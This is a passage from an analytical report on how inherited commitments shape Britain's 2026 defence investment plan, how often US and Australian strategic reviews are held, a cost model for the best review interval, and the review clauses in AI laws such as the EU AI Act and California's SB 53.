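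The committee's chair questioned the £47 billion for submarines. He recalled a budget of £41 billion, including contingency, for the four new Dreadnought boats that will carry Britain's nuclear missiles. Pocklington answered that the £47 billion also covered other submarines and maintenance, and that nuclear spending was rising because the work had expanded. RUSI, by contrast, had described "spiralling costs" on Dreadnought. Much of the detail is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise comes from new work and how much from overruns.

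Dreadnought is an inherited commitment because it is already under construction. Other nuclear items are closer to new choices. The plan includes up to 12 attack submarines, the first due to start construction in 2027, and £1.7 billion for a nuclear fuel programme. The 2025 review itself called a modernised deterrent essential, so the £63.6 billion is not simply an old plan obstructing a new strategy.

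Ajax, an armoured vehicle for the army, is a more typical case of an old programme in trouble. Dorman reported rumours in March 2026 that ministers might cancel the £6.2 billion project. Soldiers using the vehicles had suffered symptoms from severe motion sickness to noise and vibration injuries. The plan nevertheless gives Ajax another £1.1 billion over four years. Rupert Pearce, who runs defence procurement, told the committee that the money would pay for modifications and long-term support, and that all six versions should be fully operable within 12 to 18 months. He had not yet agreed with the manufacturer, General Dynamics, how to share the cost of the changes.

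The government has not said what it would owe if it cancelled Ajax, so outsiders cannot complete the calculation. But even if cancelling cost nothing, Ajax would only have to be worth more than whatever else the army could buy with the remaining money. A working fleet could easily be worth more, but one that soldiers cannot use without falling ill would not be, so the case for continuing depends on whether Pearce's repairs succeed. The remaining cost is more than £1.1 billion, because the programme is not due to be completed until after 2030.

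The government is still adding to its commitments in the Global Combat Air Programme, through which Britain is developing a fighter with Japan and Italy. The plan allots the programme £8.6 billion over four years, on top of £2.7 billion spent since 2024. More than 4,500 people work on the fighter and related British projects, and over 600 suppliers have contracts. Smith objects that the aircraft will arrive in the mid to late 2030s, while the government says the threat is closer.

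Pearce expects the £8.6 billion to take the fighter through its design phase, with most of the building still to come. In June 2026 the government said it would soon sign the next international contract. As in the worked example, ministers needed to compare the fighter with its alternatives before signing, because cancelling afterwards is likely to cost more. Leaving the programme would also let down two allies.

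Under the plan, spending on air forces would be at least £70 billion between 2030 and 2035, or £14 billion a year, compared with about £7 billion a year until then. The plan does not give the fighter's share, and the two annual figures may not cover exactly the same spending. But an aircraft entering production in those years would probably need a large part of the increase.

### What the plan cut

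Smith complains that the plan gives little indication of what will be cut, apart from a few destroyers and frigates. It does list some other cuts, but not how much each one saves.

| What stops | Stage | Intended replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Type 83 and Type 32 warships | Concept | A mix of crewed and uncrewed vessels |
| Multi-Role Strike Ship | Not yet under construction | Possibly a Dutch-led amphibious ship |
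| Skynet 6 narrowband satellites | Planned | A longer life for Skynet 5, and bought-in services |
| Wildcat army helicopters, from 2027 | In service | Drones and a new medium helicopter |
| Oldest Chinook helicopters | In service | Newer Chinooks, bought later |
| Shadow R1 surveillance aircraft | In service | None named |

The cuts fall on programmes at the beginning or end of their lives. A ship that exists only as a concept has few contracts to break, and an old helicopter has few payments left apart from its running costs. The major programmes in between, including Ajax, two other armoured vehicles and two types of frigate, all continue. Cancellation charges would produce this pattern, but the pattern alone does not prove lock-in. It could also be a sensible result, since a half-built ship is often worth finishing and an old helicopter may be the least useful item in the budget.

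There may still be gaps. The first Wildcats leave service in 2027, but the army expects to have up to 24 of the armed drones that partly replace them only by 2030.

The ministry also has a new fund that can pay the costs of breaking contracts. One passage of the plan describes it as a single sum of £500 million, and another as £500 million a year. The fund must also pay for redundancies and new computer systems. Even at £500 million a year, the £1.5 billion charge in the worked example would use up the entire fund for three years.

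### Why the detailed figures stop in 2029/30

The review was a ten-year blueprint, but the plan prices individual programmes for only four years. The government says it is leaving money unallocated from 2030 to 2035 so that it can respond to new threats and buy technology that nobody has invented yet. Pocklington told the committee that detailed figures for later years would have had a "spurious accuracy", because he did not know which drones the ministry should be buying in five years.

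The ministry has good reason to keep some money free, because a ten-year list encourages suppliers and services to treat every project on it as a promise, and each early contract makes it more expensive to change plans. The ministry also now bars new projects from starting until its senior official judges that they fit the budget, which could prevent the kind of underestimated costs that Gray described.

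The ministry also stopped there because it did not know its later budgets. The government has promised to spend 3 percent of national income on defence in the next Parliament but has not chosen the year. Pearce told the committee that without a path to the 2035 target of 3.5 percent, the ministry could not commit to the same level of detail.

The later money is less free than the word "unallocated" suggests. The plan gives minimum sums for 2030 to 2035 in eight areas, including £70 billion for air, £51 billion for buildings and bases, and £36 billion for land forces. The eight minimums total £240 billion. Nuclear work at a fifth of the budget would add about £79 billion, and people at the current annual rate would add about £98 billion. That brings the total to £417 billion, compared with £396 billion from five years at the 2029/30 budget. The estimate is rough, because some items may overlap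 and the government calls its figures indicative. But it suggests that a budget frozen at the 2029/30 level would leave nothing unallocated, so the promised flexibility depends on the promised increases.

The ministry's contingency fund also grows late. It contains no capital money in 2026/27, reaches 2 percent of the budget by 2030 and is meant to reach at least 5 percent by 2035. Before publication, RUSI warned that earlier plans had also put their contingency in the final years, where it did not prevent early cuts and never materialised.

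Suppliers would prefer firmer figures. Tan Dhesi, who chairs the House of Commons Defence Committee, asked Pearce what companies could now decide that they could not have decided under an ordinary four-year budget. Pearce cited a new training jet and munitions factories, which will run well beyond 2030, but Dhesi was not satisfied. A supplier that builds a factory wants a long order, but long orders make a programme expensive to leave.

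### Old commitments or too little money?

Old commitments may have crowded out the new strategy. *Nuclear costs crowd out key defence priorities in UK investment plan* (Shephard Media, 2026) reports that the people who wrote the review made this argument about nuclear costs on 7 July. Drones and other autonomous systems were a priority of the review, but the plan allocates them just over £5 billion, less than a tenth of the nuclear sum. That includes £1.1 billion for the next phase of an existing minehunting programme. Pearce told the committee that the £5 billion was solely for drones and excluded the navy's new uncrewed ships and the autonomous jets, but the plan's list includes both.

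The ministry was also short of money before the review began. Dorman cites auditors who found a deficit of nearly £17 billion in its last equipment plan, which covered ten years. Spread evenly, the deficit would be about £7 billion over four years, a quarter of the £28 billion the ministry later requested. Part of that request may therefore have been needed to cover the existing shortfall rather than the new strategy.

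The other reading is that the government never gave the review enough money. The settlement was £13 billion short of the ministry's request. Cancelling both Ajax and the new fighter would have released at most £9.7 billion over the four years, before deducting any payments to suppliers, and would have left two capability gaps to fill. Covering the shortfall from nuclear spending would have meant cutting that budget by about a fifth, against the review's advice.

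The shortage of money better explains the size of the problem, but inherited commitments do more to explain which programmes were cut, since the ministry mostly gave up ships it had not started and aircraft it was ready to retire. The two explanations are compatible, and Barrons, who helped write the review, also called the funding insufficient, according to the House of Lords Library. However, the £28 billion was the ministry's own figure in a negotiation, and RUSI doubted that anyone could say what that sum would achieve without a clearer account of the gaps in the existing programme.

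Pocklington accepted that carrying out the review in full would require the later spending increases. The government endorsed all 62 recommendations a year before it agreed a budget for them, so it must now fund them as well as its contracts. The National Audit Office expects to examine the plan in detail in November 2026, and the first annual update is due by July 2027. The audit and the update should show how much of the promised saving has been achieved and whether any programme has stopped during construction.

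## How often to review, and what should start a review

A ministry can sign many contracts in the four years between two reviews, which may be a reason to hold reviews more often or whenever conditions change. *Why Strategic Planning Matters to National Security* (Tama, 2016) compared American reviews that followed a shock with regularly scheduled ones. Major changes of strategy were much more likely after a shock. Scheduled reviews generally did not produce them, because the president rarely took part and senior officials made most of their key decisions in response to events.

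The calendar reviews did change how departments worked. After its reviews of 2010 and 2015, the State Department gave more weight to energy, economics, counterterrorism and cyber issues, broadened the experience of its staff and invested in data analysis. Tama argues that leaders needed the reviews to overcome powerful opponents inside the department, even though many of these ideas were not new. The Department of Homeland Security, which had brought together many older units after 2001, used its review to set common priorities and integrate its accounting systems.

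Such changes can make a department more effective without affecting which programmes it pays for. In his longer study of the quadrennial reviews, Tama found that they rarely helped leaders rank priorities or move money between programmes. The study's foreword credits the 2010 defence review with helping to shift resources towards Asia and the Pacific, but the armed services' shares of the budget hardly changed in those years.

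### The 2012 guidance

Tama's main example of a review that followed a shock is the Defense Strategic Guidance of January 2012. After Congress capped spending in 2011, President Obama ordered an unscheduled review and chaired several of its meetings. According to Cohen, the other participants were the Defense Secretary, his deputy, the head of policy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of the military commands. They bypassed most of the usual bureaucracy, and their document was less than a tenth as long as most quadrennial reviews.

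The administration decided to stop sizing forces for long stability operations and planned to cut the Army and Marine Corps by a combined 82,000 people. The planned cut was a larger and clearer change than most scheduled reviews produced.

The guidance also had serious weaknesses. It assumed that European countries would continue to provide security rather than need it, two years before Russia seized Crimea. It also assumed that the United States would leave Iraq and reduce its forces in Afghanistan, but according to Cohen neither expectation proved right. Because so few people had taken part, many officials did not know what the shift towards Asia was supposed to involve.

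The guidance was less of a threat to equipment programmes than to soldiers. It did not name any of the services, so the Air Force could present its existing purchases as a response to it. A month later, the Air Force published its own budget priorities without naming any of the guidance's new initiatives.

The Pentagon held another review in 2013 to work out the details of the cuts. The law still required a quadrennial review in 2014, regardless of the two earlier reviews, and many officials thought it repeated work they had just done.

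### Two shocks that did not reopen a review

On 11 September 2001, senior officials were still arguing about the details of that year's defence review. The next day, Rumsfeld told the official in charge to finish it, because he wanted to clear away other paperwork before fighting a war. The official adjusted the draft at home that weekend, and the Pentagon published it on 30 September. Rumsfeld could have asked Congress for more time to rethink the plan, but the report kept its theme of lighter forces while the Pentagon's attention had moved to the war.

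Russia seized Crimea just as the Pentagon published its 2014 review. The review had discussed cooperating with Russia where interests agreed, and had noted some risks from its military modernisation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not mention Russia or Europe in his own assessment of future risks. One official later admitted to Cohen that "we didn't appreciate how fundamental it was". Nobody seriously considered a new review. Planning did eventually change without another quadrennial review. By 2016, a new Defense Secretary, Ashton Carter, was basing the size of the forces on five threats, including Russia.

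Cohen concludes that budget cuts force difficult decisions quickly, while events abroad may take years to affect defence policy. A likely reason is that a budget cut makes the existing plan unaffordable from a known date, whereas a government can respond to an attack by adding money. Defence spending rose sharply after 2001, so the Pentagon could pay for a new war without immediately cancelling the weapons it had planned for a different one.

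The timing may also have mattered. Both shocks came when a review was nearly finished or had just been published, and the people who would have had to start again had spent many months on it. They might have found it easier to change direction if the shock had come a year earlier. Two cases are too few to show how often governments ignore shocks, but they show that even a very large shock may not lead to a review.

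### Did the shock or the review do the work?

The Pentagon would have had to make cuts in 2012 even without a review, because the spending limits were law. Tama also acknowledges that Obama already wanted to move away from counterinsurgency. He credits the review with persuading defence officials to accept the change and settling how to carry it out. On this account, the spending limits made some change unavoidable, and the review helped determine what would change.

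The 2012 guidance differed from an ordinary quadrennial review in that it followed a budget cut, the president led it, and few people took part. Comparing this one case with the scheduled reviews cannot separate the effects of these differences. The 2014 review helps a little, because it was scheduled and took place under the same spending limits, but with little interest from the White House. It still recommended cuts in all the services, which suggests that much of the pressure to cut came from the budget, though the Army managed to soften its share.

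There is also a selection problem, because a president who orders an extra review probably already wants to change something, while a scheduled review takes place whether or not anybody does. Larger changes would therefore tend to follow reviews ordered after a shock, even if no review had any effect. Tama's findings are good evidence that scheduled reviews seldom transform strategy by themselves, but much weaker evidence that the same reviews would have achieved more if an event had started them.

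### Eisenhower's yearly revisions

President Eisenhower held reviews much more often. His National Security Council, which included the secretaries of state, defence and the treasury, generally met once a week. Lettow's *U.S. National Security Strategy* describes how the council spent much of 1953 developing a first statement of Basic National Security Policy. Three teams argued for different strategies in front of the president, and the council then debated drafts until he approved the result that October. Revised statements followed every year from 1955 to 1959.

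The administration also connected these reviews to the budget. In August 1954 the council adopted guidelines for carrying out the policy in fiscal year 1956, according to the State Department's *Statement of Policy by the National Security Council* (1954). That fiscal year began 11 months later, in July 1955.

The table compares three versions of the policy on nuclear weapons. The first two come from the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 325th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), which sets the 1956 policy beside a proposed replacement. The third is from the 1959 statement, published in the State Department's *National Security Council Report*.

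| Version | General policy on nuclear weapons | Policy on local wars |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Combine them with other weapons and use them as the president authorises | Avoid forces so dependent on them that intervening would mean using them |
| 1957, proposed | Rely mainly on them and treat them militarily as conventional weapons | Be ready to use them, since limited use is unlikely by itself to cause general nuclear war |
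| 1959 | Rely mainly on them, with no statement that they are conventional weapons | Plan also for cases where they are unnecessary or inappropriate |

Senior officials argued at length about these important differences, but policy did not move steadily in one direction. The State Department's representative objected when the 1957 draft removed a warning about depending too much on nuclear weapons, and by 1959 some of the earlier caution had returned. In May 1957 Gordon Gray, who ran the Office of Defense Mobilization, questioned a phrase that limited chemical and biological weapons to general war. The council kept the phrase then, but the 1959 statement does not contain it.

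The same meeting shows how hard it was to stop a programme. The government was buying lead and zinc for a stockpile of strategic materials, and the draft policy would have ended most new purchases once the stockpile could last three years. Gray said the country had lead and zinc "running out of our ears", but he wanted an exception because the president had told him to support domestic mining and Congress was still considering a separate programme to do so. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey called the purchases a subterfuge to avoid raising tariffs, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson said his department could not establish any security need for them.

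Eisenhower defended part of the programme because it exchanged perishable surplus crops for durable metals and because foreign purchases helped friendly countries. After a long discussion, the council removed the paragraph from the draft, so an annual review led by the president identified a doubtful programme but postponed the decision about it. The purchases may have had some value, but nearly everyone at the table had found fault with the stockpile's official justification.

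Eisenhower had noticed the same tendency in troop deployments. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 314th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), he recalled in February that the United States had first sent six divisions to Western Europe as an emergency measure. "Now it has become permanent," he said, although he still thought that allies should provide the ground troops for their own defence.

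The division of money was also fairly stable, and the Air Force received close to half of military spending from the middle of the decade onwards. Programmes sometimes continued when the policy's wording changed, but stable wording and stable budget shares can also hide changes. In 1958 the new Defense Secretary, Neil McElroy, wrote that the existing policy had "plenty of flexibility" to adjust the balance of forces, according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*. He wanted to keep the wording so that allies would not suspect a retreat.

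Lettow admires Eisenhower's method because the council kept adjusting its policy without abandoning the basic approach. He concedes that Eisenhower may have had that approach in mind from the start, so the effect of these reviews is as hard to isolate as the effect of Obama's. Kennedy largely gave up formal strategic planning in 1961. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, suspected that strategy papers would be out of date before anyone finished them. Lettow thinks the lack of planning left Kennedy reacting to one crisis after another. That is plausible, but one of those crises was the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, which officials had begun planning under Eisenhower.

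### Australia's two-year cycle

Australia is a more recent example of a short cycle. Its governments used to publish defence white papers at irregular intervals, with nine years between the 2000 and 2009 papers and three between the 2013 and 2016 papers. The 2023 Defence Strategic Review recommended replacing them with a National Defence Strategy every two years. The government published the first in April 2024, alongside a ten-year investment programme, and the second was due in 2026.

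The 2023 review was a one-off exercise ordered by a new government, and it led the government to cut a planned purchase of infantry fighting vehicles from 450 to 129. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the new cycle makes governments more willing to cut programmes. The cycle has also run for only one two-year interval, which is too little to compare with the white papers. Each edition may also carry over the figures for eight of its ten years from the previous one, much as the Pentagon's rolling plan carries over most of its figures.

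### A simple model of the best interval

How often a government should hold reviews depends on what a review costs and how quickly the plan becomes unsuitable. The model below illustrates this but is not an estimate for any real ministry.

Let K be the cost of one review, including staff time and disruption. Between reviews, the mismatch between the plan and actual conditions follows a random walk, so it is equally likely to move in either direction at any moment. Its variance grows by s² each year. A mismatch of size x costs c × x² a year, so doubling the mismatch quadruples that cost.

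Suppose each review removes the whole mismatch. After t years, the expected squared mismatch is s²t, and its average over an interval of T years is s²T/2. The average cost per year is therefore:

K/T + cs²T/2

The first term falls as reviews become less frequent, and the second rises. The total is lowest when T = √(2K/(cs²)). If K is 4 and cs² is 0.5, the best interval is four years. If the variance is 16 times larger, the best interval falls to one year.

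In *Inattentive Producers* (2006), the economist Ricardo Reis models firms that find it costly to gather information and work out a new plan, so they do so only at intervals and follow the old plan in between. Keeping an outdated plan for a while can therefore be sensible. Persistence becomes a problem when reviews are too far apart for how fast conditions change, or when a review does not correct the plan.

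American defence reviews have usually corrected much less than the whole mismatch. If each review removes only a fifth of it, the rest carries over and the plan starts every new interval with an error. The long-run average cost per year is then about K/T + 2.28cs²T, and the best interval falls from four years to about 1.9.

That result depends on the doubtful assumption that a review held after two years corrects as large a share of the mismatch as one held after four. The last column of the table assumes instead that more frequent reviews only divide the same correction into smaller steps, so that reviews remove a fifth of any existing mismatch every four years, however many are held. All the costs use K = 4 and cs² = 0.5.

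| Years between reviews | Cost if each removes everything | Cost if each removes a fifth | Cost if all together remove a fifth every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 5.14 | 8.49 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 4.28 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| 8 | 2.50 | 9.61 | 5.28 |

If reviews work perfectly, the interval matters little, since holding them every two years or every eight costs only 25% more than every four. If more frequent reviews only divide the same correction among them, moving from every four years to every two adds nearly a whole unit of cost and hardly improves the plan.

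Making each review more effective saves more than making reviews more frequent. With a four-year cycle, raising the share each review corrects from a fifth to the whole would reduce the cost by 3.56 a year, while keeping the share at a fifth and moving to the best interval would reduce it by only about 1.29. A government unhappy with its reviews should therefore first ask why they change so little.

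### Why frequent reviews may correct less

Officials who review a strategy after two years have less new evidence. The Pentagon makes its earliest choices for a budget about 27 months before that budget year begins, so a two-year review could start before the previous one had changed any spending. Officials would know whether conditions had changed, but they could not yet tell whether their last correction had worked.

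The same groups would also bargain over each review. A service that loses an argument can reopen it two years later, so leaders may hesitate to put much effort into winning it. The stockpile discussion of 1957 illustrates how easy it is to postpone a decision when another review is coming. But a service may accept a loss more readily if it can soon try to reverse it, so frequent reviews do not necessarily lead to smaller corrections.

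Staff time also limits how often a government can hold reviews. According to Tama, the quadrennial reviews took between 10 and 18 months. That is 21 to 38 percent of a four-year cycle, and would be 42 to 75 percent of a two-year cycle. An annual review of the same length would often still be running when the next one began. Flournoy told senators in 2015 that each defence review took hundreds of participants and thousands of hours. A government could hold shorter reviews, but they would probably examine fewer programmes.

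Frequent changes can also make policy hard to follow. *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (Lay, 1954) records that by October 1954, a year after Eisenhower approved his first statement, the council's planners were drawing on seven separate papers to summarise the existing policy. The summary came with a warning not to treat it as authoritative. A junior official trying to apply the policy would have needed to know which paper took precedence.

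Suppliers face a different cost. Suppose a company must spend £100 million on tools and machinery, and then expects to earn £30 million a year for five years. Suppose also that each review has a one-in-five chance of ending the programme without compensation. The company's expected earnings then depend on when the reviews take place.

| Timing of reviews | Expected earnings over five years |
|---|---|
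| Once, after year four | £144 million |
| After years two and four | £127 million |
| After each of the first four years | £101 million |

With annual reviews, the company would barely recover its investment, and it would need about £43 million a year to expect the same £144 million. It could ask for a higher price or refuse to invest. It could also insist on a large cancellation payment from the government, which would bring back the lock-in that frequent reviews were supposed to prevent.

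The company has this problem because each review has a real chance of stopping the programme. If annual reviews almost never stopped anything, suppliers would have little to fear from them, but the government would also gain little. A ministry can reduce this conflict by holding frequent reviews only for programmes that are cheap to stop, and by signing contracts that end at review dates. For a shipyard or an aircraft factory, a longer interval between reviews is probably worthwhile, even if the programme fits current strategy less well as a result.

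### Calendar or trigger?

A government could avoid unnecessary reviews by waiting until something important changed. If officials in the model could always see the mismatch at no cost, they could start a review as soon as it reached a chosen size, and each review would again remove all of it. With the best size, reviews would be √(6K/(cs²)) years apart on average, or about 6.9 years with the original figures. The average cost would be 1.15 a year, compared with 2.00 for the best fixed schedule.

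Such a trigger saves money because the government holds no review while the plan still fits and, when conditions change quickly, can hold one without waiting for a scheduled date. But real officials must pay to monitor the size of the mismatch. With these figures, monitoring is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.85 a year, about a fifth of the cost of a full review.

Officials may also misread what they see. The seizure of Crimea was public, yet they failed to grasp its importance for their strategy. In 2001 and 2014, the people who decided whether to start another review had just finished one and had good reasons not to want another. A trigger that relies on the same people's judgement could easily fail in the same way. A measured threshold, such as a budget cut of a stated size or a stated delay in a major programme, would depend less on their judgement, but few changes in a country's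 security are so easy to measure.

Triggers are especially bad at catching slow changes. Snyder, who analysed all the issues raised at National Security Council meetings from 1947 to 1993, found that current crises were very likely to reach the agenda and that managing them reduced the attention given to other matters. If only crises could start a review, a programme that became a little less useful every year might never be reviewed. A fixed review date at least gives officials a reason to look at it.

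Reacting to events can also cause expensive swings. According to Lettow, Eisenhower was exasperated that the Truman administration had cut security spending drastically after the Second World War and then increased it rapidly, partly because of the Korean War. Some increase was unavoidable once the war began, but a government that changes its plans only after a shock is likely to be hiring people and ordering equipment at the same time as everyone else.

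Scheduled and triggered reviews can complement each other. Scheduled reviews can detect slow decline, provided that they examine programmes and money as well as general priorities, while a trigger can bring the next review forward after a sudden change. The US Defense Secretary's yearly report to Congress on whether the strategy needs revising is a low-effort form of monitoring. It would be stronger if somebody outside the department checked the Secretary's conclusion.

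The interval between scheduled reviews should also restart after a full review triggered by an event. A department could abuse this rule by ordering a superficial review to postpone a serious one, so the triggered review should have to cover the same programmes and budgets as the scheduled review it replaces. Obama's 2012 guidance, which did not even name the services, would not have qualified. If it had, the Pentagon could have skipped its 2014 review and held the next one in 2016, four years after the guidance.

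## Which review cycles AI policy already has

Several AI laws already require scheduled reviews, though most of the first ones are not yet due. These laws mainly set rules for companies. A rule stays in force until somebody changes the law, and keeping it costs the government little, whereas a funded programme depends on budget baselines and contracts.

The table lists the main review clauses as of December 2026. The last column covers public spending tied to each instrument.

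| Instrument | Interval | Who can change it | Default if nobody acts | Money attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU lists of banned and high-risk AI uses | Yearly | Parliament and Council for bans; mainly the Commission for high-risk uses | Lists stay the same | None |
| EU AI Act as a whole | By August 2029, then every four years | Parliament and Council | Act continues | None directly |
| EU computing threshold | None; "when necessary" | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Threshold stays the same | None |
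| Definitions in California's SB 53 | Yearly from January 2027 | State legislature | Definitions stay the same | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yearly report by an oversight office | State legislature | Act continues | The office's running costs |
| US national AI research plan | At least every three years | White House and federal agencies | Old plan stays; the wider initiative ends in 2031 | Research budgets voted yearly |
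| White House AI Action Plan (2025) | None | President | Plan stays until a president replaces it | None of its own |
| AI steering committee in the US defence act for 2026 | One report, due January 2027 | Congress | Committee ends in December 2027 | Part of the defence budget |
| South Korea's national AI plan | Every three years | Science minister, with a presidential committee | The law behind the plan continues | Budgets voted yearly |

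A missed review does not end any of these policies. The two American bodies with expiry dates will close on those dates whether or not anyone has reviewed them.

### Europe's first yearly review

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, places duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Article 112* reproduces the review clause, which requires the Commission to assess the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. By August 2028, the Commission must also consider whether the high-risk list needs new areas, and by August 2029 it must review the whole Act. It must then repeat both of these wider reviews every four years. The clause includes no consequence for a late report.

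The first yearly assessment, the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), is dated 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the AI Act entered into force. On a plain reading, Article 112(1) called for an assessment by August 2025. Much of the report's evidence was old by the time the report appeared, because the Commission had consulted national officials in May and June 2025 and its search of a database of AI incidents stopped at the end of May 2025.

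The search covered 3,791 incidents, and the Commission examined about 30 percent of them in more detail. It found one potential gap in the bans, for systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Most of the national officials it consulted saw no need to change the bans, and many said the same about the high-risk list. The main reason they gave was that the rules had hardly begun to apply, so nobody had much experience with them.

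The method also favoured the existing lists. The Commission received 547 responses to a public consultation and counted respondents who skipped the relevant question as satisfied with the current list. It can add a high-risk use only if it finds a risk at least as great as those already listed, and can remove one only if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk. Uses already on the list stay there without fresh proof, much like established programmes in the Pentagon's plan. These tests are reasonable because companies need some stability in the rules, but they make "no change" the likely result of most reviews.

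### A threshold with no review date

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can change this figure through a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission must do so "when necessary", but the law sets no date for deciding whether it is.

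By July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note then listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. But in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The version of the law dated 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

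This is the clearest case of rigidity among the AI rules, but the threshold isn't obviously too low. If each year the computing used to train the largest models grows fourfold and better methods cut the computing needed for any given ability to a third, then after three years a threshold meant to catch only the leading models should be 64 times its original level, and one meant to catch a fixed level of ability should be a twenty-seventh of it. Under the Act, the threshold should reflect the state of the art, which favours raising it, but a legislator worried mainly about dangerous abilities could reasonably want to leave it alone or lower it.

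### Six days before the deadline

European legislators moved much faster on the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) became law on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Duties for the listed high-risk uses will now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

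According to the law's preamble, the delay happened because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. Without standards, companies would have had to comply before anyone had settled what compliance meant in practice. This is a better reason for delay than a general dislike of regulation, but the delay also gave more time to the governments and standards bodies that caused the problem.

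The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new law also gave the Commission's AI Office stronger powers of investigation and banned, from 2 December 2026, the systems for generating abusive images that the yearly review had identified. The review is unlikely to have been the main cause of the ban, because it appeared only 27 days before Parliament's vote, when the bill was already six months old.

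Under the bargaining models, the threshold should have changed first, because the Commission can start that change alone, while postponing the high-risk duties needs agreement from both Parliament and the Council. The postponement came first, probably because of what would have happened by default. Without it, many companies would have faced new costs on a known date, whereas leaving the threshold alone only increases the number of models above it.

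The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to its confirmation that the standards were ready. For the listed uses, the duties would have applied six months after that confirmation, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties will not start early if the standards are finished early.

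Some effects of the delay will outlast it. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the new requirements start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of the same model. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

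Parliament and the Council postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but did not change the review dates. The wider review of the high-risk list is still due by 2 August 2028, now eight months after most of those duties begin instead of two years. The Commission could hardly judge the high-risk rules in 2026 because companies did not yet have to follow them, and it may have little more evidence in 2028.

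### American states and federal plans

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the state's Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

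The department can only recommend changes. The National Law Review expects the yearly review to change the law's scope over time, but each change would need a new vote. If the department misses its date or legislators ignore its advice, the old definitions stay in force.

SB 53 also includes a programme, a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The law's duties on companies apply without any further vote, but CalCompute depends on the legislature providing money. In a tight budget year, it could easily lose funding while the duties remain in force.

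New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will report on it every year. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. Congress could override all of these state rules without a state review. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the rules' main requirements into federal law and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that the state laws could end years before the federal replacement works, because the replacement relies on tests and auditors that do not yet exist.

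How long a federal policy lasts depends heavily on its legal form. The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed as part of the defence authorisation act for 2021, remained in force through the changes of president in 2021 and 2025. It requires the research plan in the table and ends the initiative after ten years. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, which gives it a regular chance to revise the AI provisions in earlier acts, but most of those provisions do not expire annually.

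Executive policy has been less durable. President Biden signed an order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Biden's administration also issued a rule in January 2025 that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

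The new administration soon changed its own emphasis too. It began by removing what it saw as barriers to AI development, but in early June 2026 the White House issued an order on advanced AI and security. Khan says the order focuses on voluntary checks before companies release their models. No scheduled review prompted any of these changes.

South Korea has the closest parallel to a defence review. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires the science minister to draw up a national plan every three years. The country has not yet completed a cycle, so it is too early to say whether the plan will redirect money or repeat existing commitments.

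### Edinburgh's supercomputer

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of a national supercomputer for AI and other research. The Labour government elected in July 2024 shelved the £800 million project that August, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a group of computers for AI researchers. Ministers said that their predecessors had promised the money without budgeting for it.

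The project was therefore unusually easy to stop. It had political support and a site, but no secure place in the department's spending plans and no large contract for the machine. Isambard-AI, a £225 million computer in Bristol, was further along, as the government had already arranged for a supplier to build it. It opened in July 2025. Two projects are a small sample, but the difference between them fits the pattern of cuts in Britain's defence plan.

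Labour changed course within a year. An AI plan published in January 2025 promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, and in June the prime minister announced £1 billion for more computing power. In that month's spending review, the government also revived the Edinburgh computer with up to £750 million, about ten months after ministers had shelved it.

By then, Edinburgh University had spent £31 million on a building for the machine. Under the avoidable-cost test, that money was not a reason to continue, but the finished building made Edinburgh cheaper than a site where construction had not started. Part of the earlier project therefore influenced the new one, even though the government had cancelled the earlier project's funding.

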